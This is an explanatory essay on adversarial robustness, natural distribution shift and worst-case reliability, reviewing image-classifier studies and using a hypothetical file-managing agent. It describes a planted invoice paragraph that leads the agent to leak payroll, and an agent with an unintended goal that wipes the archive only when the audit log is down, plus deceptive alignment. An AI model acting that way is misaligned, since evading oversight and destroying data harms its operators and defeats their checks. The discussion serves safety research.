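# Three meanings of robustness in AI safety: crafted inputs, natural distribution shift and worst-case reliability

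## What are the three things that "robust" can mean?

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a usable claim of robustness has to name the system, the behaviour that counts as acceptable and the condition under which someone checks that behaviour. AI safety researchers disagree mainly about the condition, and they have three fairly different ones in mind.

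An AI agent, meaning a language model with access to software tools, might manage a company's files. It reads incoming documents, sorts them, answers questions about them and deletes them when the retention rules require it. A stranger could email an invoice containing a paragraph, refined by trial and error, that gets the agent to forward the payroll folder to an outside address. Or the company could move to new software that writes dates in a different order and renames half the columns, and the agent could start to misfile contracts. Or the agent could have picked up a goal in training that its developers never intended. It might handle every file correctly for months, then one night, when the backups and the audit log are both down, do something the developers trained it not to do.

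An engineer could call any of these a failure of robustness. The planted invoice exposes poor *adversarial robustness*, the new date format is a *natural distribution shift*, and the night without backups is a failure of *worst-case reliability*. Much of the technical literature recognises only adversarial and natural robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the European Union's AI Act, reports that this division is common, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. Neither category covers an agent that waits for an opportunity like the night without backups. That concern comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

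### The definitions in symbols

Ordinary training starts from an average, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a document with a request attached, and y is the right response to it. D is the distribution of such pairs that the training data comes from. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The loss L measures how badly the model does on x when the right response is y, and 𝔼 means the average over pairs from D. A model with a low average loss does well on typical documents but can still do terribly on unusual ones.

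Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on inputs that someone has deliberately crafted to make it fail. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is a change in S, and "max" means that the attacker picks the one that does the most harm. In their image experiments, S contained every change that shifted no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount. If S includes making no change, this loss cannot be lower than the ordinary loss.

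This formula's guarantee applies only within S. The formula takes the worst case for each document and then averages over documents, so a model could score very well and still fail on one starting document in a million.

A natural distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data met in use that nobody designed to cause failure. Robustness to it means a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

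where Q is the new mix of inputs and everything else stays as before. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes several ways for Q to differ from D. In covariate shift the inputs look different but the right answer for each stays the same, as with the new date format. In label shift the same kinds of case turn up in different proportions, say a quarter with far more invoices than contracts. Concept drift changes the right answer itself, which is what a new retention law would do to the file agent.

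Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The model does superbly on test images, partly because the positive and negative images came from different collections and differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders. It does worse on images that look different, even though nobody has attacked it.

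"Natural" is a slightly misleading word here, because it describes how the inputs are selected, not where they come from. Owotogbe and colleagues include synthetic changes, as long as nobody introduces them maliciously. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such changes by reordering data fields, altering date formats and renaming the parameters of software tools. They then divided each agent's success rate after the change by its success rate before. Most of the 15 models scored close to the maximum, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded without altering their meaning. The file agent's trouble with dates may therefore be one of the easier problems for recent models, though Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

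Worst-case reliability drops the average altogether. It is the property of producing no catastrophic output on any input the model could meet in use, whatever the cause of the failure would be:

$$C\big(M_\theta(x)\big)=0\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

M_θ(x) is the model's output on x. C is a catastrophe test, equal to 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and X is the set of all inputs the model could receive in use. The formula has no y because the output need not be correct, so an agent that refuses every request passes.

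For that reason, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, require the model both to perform well on average and never to fail catastrophically. They assume that during training some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any example, which is a strong assumption for an agent whose actions are hard to understand. They also concede that current techniques may not be able to prevent every catastrophe. A weaker requirement is that the tail risk, the probability that C equals 1 on an input from actual use, be very small. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate that probability without finding any input on which the model behaves badly.

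The word "reliable" can mislead here because its meaning varies. Vandenburgh explains that philosophers of knowledge call a model reliable if a high proportion of its outputs are correct, which is close to the ordinary average at the top of this list and far from "never". Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for a different set of properties, measured under everyday variation, and leave out both attacks and whether the agent's goals are right. They point out that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated in their sense while pursuing goals at odds with what its user wants.

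### Two meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" causes more confusion than "reliable". The research organisation FAR.AI uses the phrase "adversarial (worst-case) robustness" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), as many specialists would. In adversarial robustness, "worst case" means the worst input in a fixed set, usually the inputs close to some ordinary input, while in worst-case reliability it covers any input that could turn up in use.

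A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose one added sentence can make the file agent put an invoice in the wrong folder, but no input can make it destroy or leak anything. Its adversarial robustness is poor, but its worst-case reliability is perfect. An agent has good adversarial robustness but poor worst-case reliability if no added sentence causes an error, yet it wipes the archive when the system clock shows a certain date.

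The formulas become more similar as the attacker gains freedom. If S lets the attacker turn any document into any input in X, and L counts only catastrophes, then a model with zero loss on every starting document meets the requirement for worst-case reliability. This is a serious reason to treat the subjects as one, and the work of Ziegler and colleagues fits this view. They note that most adversarial training on images considers small changes, whereas they allow adversarial examples of any form because they want to avoid every feasible failure.

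In practice a gap remains, because real attackers control only some of the conditions a system faces. The stranger can write the invoice but probably cannot take the audit log offline. A defence that holds against everything the stranger could send does not cover the log failing by itself.

### Accident and strategy

Ziegler and colleagues list three ways that worst-case reliability can fail. The data can shift, an adversary can intervene, or a failure too improbable to have appeared in training can occur even though nothing has changed. In the last case, for example, a rare combination of characters in a file name might make the agent read "archive" as "delete". The agent would make the same mistake if that file name came up in a test.

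The other route is strategic misbehaviour, in which a model pursuing an unintended goal competently takes a harmful action on inputs where it judges that action worthwhile. The model understands the file, but whether it misbehaves depends on its own estimate of the situation, including whether anyone is watching. Testers may therefore find it hard to reproduce the inputs on which it fails. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls incompetence in a new situation *benign* failure and competent pursuit of an unintended goal *malign* failure.

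The difference matters for what a search for failures can prove. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to study attacks, including one that applies even when no attacker is expected. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion tries from one that never fails, but if a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that chance will not either. This argument seems right for accidents, provided the adversary can search the inputs that chance might produce. It applies less easily to a model that misbehaves strategically, because the adversary would have to present an opportunity to misbehave that the model believes is real. The Alignment Research Center singles out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to some other goal, as a particularly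 dangerous case in which training against discovered failures might not work.

### Who selects the bad input

| | Who or what selects the bad input | The model when it fails | Damage | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | An attacker who searches for it | Usually confused | Whatever the attacker can extract, as often as the attack works | Low loss against the strongest attack in the allowed set |
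| Robustness to natural distribution shift | Nobody | Confused | Usually many ordinary errors | Nearly the same performance on Q as on D |
| Worst-case reliability, rare accident | Usually chance | Confused | Catastrophic | No catastrophic output on any input in use |
| Worst-case reliability, strategic misbehaviour | The model, which acts only where it judges the action worthwhile | Competent | Catastrophic | No catastrophic output on any input in use |

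Some of the table's entries are less exact than they look. An agent that obeys a planted paragraph follows the wrong source of instructions, but it may carry them out very skillfully. A natural shift can also cause a disaster if the system controls something dangerous.

The column on selection is the most reliable, and one experiment shows why it deserves emphasis. Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at Berkeley, described it to the podcast host Daniel Filan. Gleave and colleagues took simulated footballers that a team at OpenAI had trained for at least 500 million time steps. They then trained a goalkeeper, for at most 20 million steps, purely to beat one particular kicker. The goalkeeper fell over and wriggled on the ground without trying to save anything, and the kicker failed to kick the ball and sometimes fell over too.

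The team also tried a goalkeeper that moved at random, which looks much the same to a human viewer. It did not make the kicker fail the way the goalkeeper found by a search aimed at that kicker did, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to cause the failure.

Natural shifts, unlike crafted inputs, do not usually result from a search for a model's weaknesses. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Real shifts are often less harmful than this worst case, and then the method gives up performance to protect against distributions that never occur. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends both kinds of protection for deployed agents, because natural shifts cause silent failures and attackers cause targeted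 ones.

### Threat models and adversarial training

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they may change, what they know and what they want. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of adversarial robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters. Following a rule from cryptography, they assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

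Research and practice have diverged most over what the attacker may change. Many papers on images allow only tiny alterations, so some readers take smallness to be part of the definition of an adversarial example, or crafted input. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", rejects that reading. Goodfellow (2018) concedes that there is no standard definition, but prefers one that covers any input an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it was made by slightly changing another input.

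*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same definition and describes a range of limits on what the attacker may submit. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an ordinary input and may alter it only in ways no human could detect. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks real, or any input that carries a required payload, such as working malware. The loosest allow any input at all. In the paper's example of a content-preserving attack, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright detector. Viewers can see the cropping but do not mind. The stranger's invoice is one of the looser cases, because it was not made by altering a given input and has to look like an invoice only if a person is likely to open it.

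Results under one threat model do not convert into results under another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or attackers' aims, because the figures measure different risks. Carlini and colleagues, however, write that failure to withstand small changes almost certainly implies failure against realistic attackers, although withstanding small changes does not imply success against them.

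Adversarial training is the usual remedy. Mądry and colleagues describe it as alternating between finding the change δ that raises the loss most and adjusting θ to lower the loss on the altered input. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images in CIFAR10, a harder standard set of small photographs. Ziegler and colleagues describe the procedure more generally as finding inputs on which a model does especially poorly and training it on them. This version doesn't require small changes or an outside attacker, so developers can use it to look for catastrophic failures before deployment. How well it works depends on how well the search covers the inputs that matter.

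### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a rare failure matters depends on the setting. Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, retraining is enough to deal with natural distribution shift. If the file agent misfiles contracts for a week after the change of software, staff correct the errors, developers retrain the agent, and the mistakes do little harm overall.

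Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions made before new data can influence the model, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total performance to fall short of a well-aligned model's by at most an amount of order ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. An agent that can destroy the only copy of the archive makes ρ enormous. Christiano allows that even when stakes are low, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

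In a high-stakes setting, one failure can be catastrophic, so good average performance is not enough. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes two main parts of the alignment problem, avoiding catastrophes and the difficulty of judging a system's outputs, and credits the division to Christiano. An early version of the idea appears in *learning with catastrophes* (2016), which proposes a general model of catastrophic failure for designers of learning algorithms to work on.

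### One agent, four scores

The numbers in this example are invented. The loss is 1 when the file agent mishandles a document and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate.

- On last year's documents the agent mishandles 2%, an ordinary loss of 0.02.
- An attacker who knows the model may add up to 200 words to any incoming document. For 60% of documents some addition makes the agent fail, so the loss under attack is 0.60.
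- After the company changes its software the agent mishandles 9%, a loss under Q of 0.09.
- On one request in five million, on average, the agent irrecoverably wipes the archive. The tail risk is 0.0000002, and the agent fails the requirement for worst-case reliability outright.

At ten million requests a year, the company can expect to lose its archive about twice a year. A test on 100,000 ordinary requests has roughly a 2% chance of including a request that causes this loss.

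Giving severe errors more weight in the average isn't enough to measure worst-case reliability, because a test sample will nearly always miss the rare ones. If a wiped archive counts as a million misfiled documents, the true average loss rises by 0.2, ten times the contribution of all the ordinary errors, but the average measured in the test will still nearly always be about 0.02.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that an average can hide a rare disaster. But their separate safety score can hide one too, because it is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. If wiping the archive were the agent's only violation and had the maximum severity of 1, the agent would score 0.9999998.

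Whether a bigger test would reveal the failure depends on why the agent wiped the archives. If the rare file name triggered it, the company will eventually see a failure by drawing more requests from the same source. If the agent wipes archives only when the audit log is down, even a billion test requests with the log running will show no failures.

Suppose the developers train the agent on crafted invoices and the loss under attack falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The definitions alone do not determine whether the other three numbers also fall, stay the same or rise.

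## Does resisting crafted inputs also help with natural changes in the data?

Usually it does not, at least for image classifiers, where researchers have measured it most. The exceptions are regular enough to guess roughly which natural changes a model hardened against attack will handle better and which worse.

### The ImageNet testbed

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. It tested them under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 whose designers had tried to make them robust (by adversarial training, for example) and 30 trained on far more data than the usual set.

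In the study, a shift counted as "natural" only if the test photographs were unmodified. Images with added noise or simulated fog therefore counted as synthetic, along with crafted inputs, even though noise and fog aren't designed to fool a particular model. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, which repeated the collection process behind the original test set; ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms; and neighbouring frames from videos. Another test, ImageNet-A, is a borderline case because it contains only photographs that one particular model had misclassified.

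Plain accuracy gets in the way of any such comparison. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the shifted photographs, but it lost 14 points where A lost only 5. To separate the two effects, the team plotted the ordinary models' accuracy on each shifted test against their accuracy on the original test. The points fell close to a line, and for ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect. They then defined a model's *effective robustness* as its height above that line:

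$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the original and shifted tests, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Because a technique could raise ρ by lowering acc₁, there is a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is the change in acc₂ when the technique is applied to a model. A useful technique has to raise both.

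Very few did. Excluding the ordinary models, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Robustness to some corruptions, including brightness and blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than robustness to others did, but models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on the newly collected test sets.

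The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. One model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. These gains were small for so much data. In the best case, accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of 8.6, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Removing images or categories from the standard training set lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Quantity alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the exception, and the team could not say what does.

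Adversarial training did help on two datasets. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. Their relative robustness was negative, though (−8.5 points for one common architecture), so a developer who wanted the most correct answers on those frames would still have chosen the ordinary model. The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above the line there and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

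### What later models show

All of those models date from 2020 or earlier. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the analysis on 326 image models, including many newer ones. They controlled for accuracy more simply, by dividing each model's score on a hard test by its score on the ordinary one. They found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or changes of domain, such as sketches and renditions.

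They also compared adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. With adversarial training, robustness to attacks rose from 0.12 to 0.52, but robustness to changes of domain did not change significantly (0.60 to 0.63). Ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying ordinary accuracy by robustness to changes of domain shows that the ordinary models classified roughly 49% of the images from other domains correctly, and the adversarially trained ones roughly 47%.

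Even without adversarial training, robustness to attacks can rise while robustness to natural changes falls. One long training recipe raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut robustness to changes of domain from 0.52 to 0.31 and to corruptions from 0.50 to 0.06. Fine-tuning models that had first learned from unlabelled images improved robustness to both attacks and changes of domain, so the two can share a cause without one producing the other.

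Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shift developed differently during training. They fine-tuned 231 vision models and tested them repeatedly as they trained. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% within 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy settled near 90%. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on new visual domains rose and then levelled off, following ordinary accuracy. None of these models had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how such training would affect either kind of robustness.

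Vision-language models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, learn from pictures paired with text, usually collected from the web. Hesse and colleagues found that these models did about as well on images from other domains as on ordinary photographs, but resisted attacks less well than comparable models trained without text. The benefit on other domains was much larger than the one Taori and colleagues had seen from extra data. The models also did better on new domains than other models trained on similarly large datasets, so dataset size is probably not the only reason.

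Hardening CLIP against attack can undo some of that benefit. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, report these accuracies, in per cent, on images that nobody had attacked:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.5 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on different web data | 72.8 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 59.6 |
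| OpenAI's CLIP, hardened on ImageNet (FARE²) | 74.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| The same, against perturbations twice as large (FARE⁴) | 70.8 | 43.9 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 56.7 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarially trained on web data | 74.8 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 |

FARE² keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and on sketches but loses 15.5 points on ObjectNet. The comparison includes no model fine-tuned on ImageNet without attacks, so part of that loss may come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Comparing FARE² with FARE⁴ gives better evidence of the attacks' effect, since only the size of the perturbations changes. From FARE² to FARE⁴, accuracy falls by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 9.5 on ObjectNet.

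ΔCLIP, which was trained on perturbed images throughout, does much better, and under a standard attack it classifies 60% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 17% for FARE². But it is also a larger model trained on different data, and the two versions of CLIP with no hardening differ by 9 points on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP's scores therefore don't show how adversarial training at scale affects performance under natural shift, though they suggest that the steep losses are avoidable.

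*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of 22 vision-language models, supports the same conclusion. Hardened versions of CLIP scored 34% on ImageNet-A, worse than plain CLIP, and also did worse on photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck to them. Those photographs are crafted inputs, so in this case hardening against one kind of attack did not protect against another.

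There is little evidence for language models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) compared performance on altered prompts with performance on product reviews and medical cases in three models that are now old. The correlation was about zero in one model, negative in another and positive in the third. I would not conclude much from the signs, because each correlation was based on only a few points, the team assumed that the reviews and medical cases were unlike the training data, and the method meant to resist attacks lowered accuracy under attack for two of the three models on one of the benchmarks.

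Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) noted in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained language models still comply with harmful requests when these are rephrased in the past tense or translated. They attributed this to training that covers too little of the range of ordinary prompts.

### How adversarial training can favour the wrong cue

If hardening and natural shift have little to do with each other, that could explain why hardening doesn't help with natural shift, but not why accuracy drops on ObjectNet. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) offer a short algebraic explanation for the drop in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*.

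Their model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of a list of features X, with weights θ. *Core* features determine Y, while *spurious* features are only correlated with the core ones in the training data, as the empty space above a patient's shoulders was correlated with the diagnosis in the Covid-19 example. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features a weight of zero, because they add no information once the core features are known.

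An attacker may now add a change δ to the features, of size at most ε. Size can mean several things, and the usual choices are called norms. Under the ℓ₁ norm the changes to all features, added up, may not exceed ε. Under ℓ₂ the limit applies to the square root of the sum of their squares, and under ℓ∞ to each feature separately. The most an attacker can move the prediction is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's norm:

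- against ℓ₁ attacks, it is the largest single weight;
- against ℓ₂ attacks, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights;
- against ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs.

The attacker always pushes in the direction in which the model is already wrong, so the squared error becomes (|Y − ⟨X,θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where ⟨X,θ⟩ is the weighted sum. Averaging over normally distributed data gives

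$$L=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where σ_θ² is the ordinary average squared error. The other two terms penalise large weights. Adversarial training will therefore accept a somewhat larger ordinary error if it can make ‖θ‖_q smaller, and one way to do that is to shift some weight from the core features to the spurious ones.

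In a small example with invented numbers, a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Y equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. One model uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0). The second has weights (0.7, 0.25), which are close to the best choice against an ℓ₂ attack. The second model's ordinary error is 0.3² + 0.25² − 2(0.9)(0.3)(0.25) + 0.1² = 0.0275, and the other errors follow from the formula.

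| Average squared error | Core feature only | Mixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| ℓ₁ attack | 0.340 | 0.243 |
| ℓ₂ attack | 0.340 | 0.264 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.340 | 0.379 |
| ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature on a scale three times larger | 0.340 | 0.285 |
| No attack, correlation gone | 0.010 | 0.163 |

The mixed model has the lower loss under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks. An attacker can apply the whole perturbation to the one feature the core-only model uses, but must split it between the mixed model's two features or leave one unchanged. Shrinking the core-only model's weight to about 0.93 would help slightly, reducing its loss under the ℓ₂ attack only to 0.322.

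An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the maximum allowed amount at once, so spreading the weight across features doesn't help. It does help if the spurious feature naturally varies over a wider range than the core feature. The model then needs only a small weight on the spurious feature (0.083 in the table), and a perturbation large enough to spoil the core feature hardly affects the spurious one.

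The last row shows the natural shift, in which the two features are no longer correlated. The mixed model's error rises about sixfold, while the core-only model's error does not change.

Moayeri and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. On corrupted photographs, where noise or blur affects object and background alike, accuracy fell only in proportion to ordinary accuracy. It fell further on ObjectNet, which removes the usual backgrounds and viewpoints. When they pasted objects onto backgrounds from the wrong category, one classifier trained against ℓ₂ attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ models showed a larger drop in this test than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did, which fits the algebra reasonably well.

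Dividing features into core and spurious is a simplification, since the two are often mixed in the same pixels of a photograph. ObjectNet changes several things at once, so it can't show that background alone causes the errors. The images with pasted backgrounds are better evidence of the background's effect.

### When perturbations help

A cue can also be spurious and fragile. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which the trade-off reverses. They considered a classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the right answer in training and how cleanly each feature separated the two classes. To simplify the mathematics, they trained one classifier on clean data, perturbed the data against it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data.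 They then tested the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the right answer.

When the spurious feature matched the correct answer only moderately often, small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy after the shift across a wide range of settings. When it matched nearly always, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was the easier one in that case, both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ perturbations could reduce accuracy. ℓ₂ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any setting.

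The effect of a perturbation depends on how strongly each feature separates the classes. As a rough example, suppose the core feature averages 2 units in the direction of the right answer and the spurious feature averages 1 unit when it agrees. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 takes half a unit from each, which is a quarter of the core feature's signal and half of the spurious feature's. When the spurious feature points to the wrong answer, the same perturbation strengthens that wrong signal. A classifier trained to resist such perturbations should therefore rely less on the spurious feature. If the two averages were swapped, the spurious feature would keep more of its signal than the core feature.

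Standard adversarial training gave matching results, but all of these results are for linear classifiers on artificial data, and Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable the features of real data are. I think their result still helps make sense of ImageNet-R. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training made models rely much more on shape and less on texture, raising the share of decisions based on shape from 0.29 to 0.72. Small changes to pixels easily spoil fine texture, and a painting or a sculpture changes texture while keeping shape. A background of grass or sky is harder to erase with small changes, and ObjectNet changes backgrounds. If this is right, adversarial training helps when the natural shift removes a cue that an attacker could also have removed with small changes to pixels, and hurts when it removes a cue that the attacker could not.

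Synthetic training examples can help if they target the right cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large vision-language models on such examples helped them better handle misleading patterns they had not seen before.

The other evidence for transfer comes from corrupted images. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work by Ford and others that links resistance to attacks with resistance to random noise, and say their own data largely agree with such findings. Hesse and colleagues cite two more studies, by Jo and Bengio in 2017 and Liu and others in 2025, that found the kind of link they could not find themselves.

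Some of this disagreement may come from ordinary accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained 6,466 network designs on small photographs and ranked them by accuracy with and without attacks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.32 in an earlier benchmark of the same designs under ordinary training. So in a collection of adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack will correlate with nearly anything that ordinary accuracy correlates with, including accuracy on blurred or foggy pictures. A link with random noise is still plausible, since noise is the natural change most like a small perturbation. For corruptions in general, I would want the correlation to hold after controlling for ordinary accuracy, and in the largest recent comparison it did not.

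### The worst perturbation as the worst distribution

There is a mathematical reason to expect more transfer than experiments find. Define the distance d(Q, D) between two distributions as the smallest r for which one can turn D into Q by moving every example by at most r and leaving its label alone. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]=\max_{Q:\,d(Q,D)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

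The left side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. The right side is the average loss under the worst distribution within distance ε of the training data.

The two sides are equal because each is at least as large as the other. If an attacker moves every example to the worst point within its reach, the moved examples form a distribution within distance ε of the original, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, every example in any such Q started within ε of its current position, so its loss cannot exceed what the attacker could have achieved from that starting point. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right.

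This makes adversarial training a form of distributionally robust optimisation. A model with low loss under attack is guaranteed to have low loss under every distribution shift inside the neighbourhood. To that extent, robustness to crafted inputs and robustness to distribution shift are the same problem.

Natural shifts rarely stay within the limits that experiments place on crafted changes. A common limit in image experiments lets each colour value move by at most 4 steps out of 255. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range moves every value by about 25 steps, except those already near the maximum. Measured pixel by pixel, a photograph of a chair from above is far from any training photograph of a chair from the front, even if a person easily sees the resemblance.

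Some shifts lie at an infinite distance because the labels have to stay fixed. Under that constraint, changing individual documents, however much, can't turn the file agent's old mix of invoices and contracts into a new one or produce the answers that a new retention law requires.

If ε is large enough for the neighbourhood to include the brighter photograph, the neighbourhood also includes every picture whose pixels have each moved by a tenth of the range in some unrelated direction. No camera produces most of those pictures, and the model loses accuracy in order to handle them. A different kind of neighbourhood can work better. Taori and colleagues describe a version of the method that minimises the loss on the worst of several groups defined by the developers. This protects against a change in the proportions of those groups, but it doesn't help with groups that nobody thought to define.

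The formula doesn't cover inputs outside the neighbourhood. Whether a model handles them correctly depends on which cues it has learned.

### When to expect transfer

Training against crafted inputs is most likely to help with natural changes that resemble the perturbations used in training, such as random noise or the difference between neighbouring video frames. It is next most likely to help with changes that remove cues the attacker could also have removed. In both cases the gain has to outweigh the loss of ordinary accuracy, and on the video frames it didn't. I expect no benefit when the proportions in the data or the right answers change, and some harm when the shift removes a cue that was reliable in training and that the attacker couldn't alter. Broad and varied training data is still more likely to help with natural shift, though plain CLIP shows that it can leave a model defenceless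 against attack.

Training the file agent on crafted invoices could therefore raise its error rate after the change of software. The attacker could add text to a document but not rename its columns, so the agent might learn to rely more on the column names than on the text, and the new software changes those names.

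## Is deliberate misbehaviour on rare inputs just another kind of distribution shift?

Some researchers use "failure under distribution shift" to describe both a file agent that can't handle renamed columns and one that deliberately wipes the archive, but only after the audit log fails. The description is nearly always accurate, but it is less useful than it sounds because the usual remedies for a shift depend on testers reproducing the new conditions, and a strategic model can misbehave only under conditions that testers cannot reproduce.

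### Why Christiano separated benign from malign failures

Christiano distinguished benign from malign failures in 2018. A benign failure happens when a system meets a new situation and handles it badly. The system may act erratically or end up serving an attacker, so most successful crafted inputs cause benign failures too. Christiano compared these failures to security holes, which give people new ways to hurt each other but don't push the world consistently away from what humans value. Like human incompetence, they can still be disastrous when the stakes are high. Malign failures consistently push the world towards whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, so Christiano saw them as a threat to humanity even without any other dangerous technology.

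In this view, only malign failures have to be eliminated in the worst case. Christiano thought that removing every benign failure was unnecessary and impossible, while malign failures seemed less likely and perhaps avoidable altogether. This aim is narrower than worst-case reliability, which covers catastrophes from any cause. If an agent wipes the archive because it misread an odd file name, the failure is benign, but the agent still lacks worst-case reliability.

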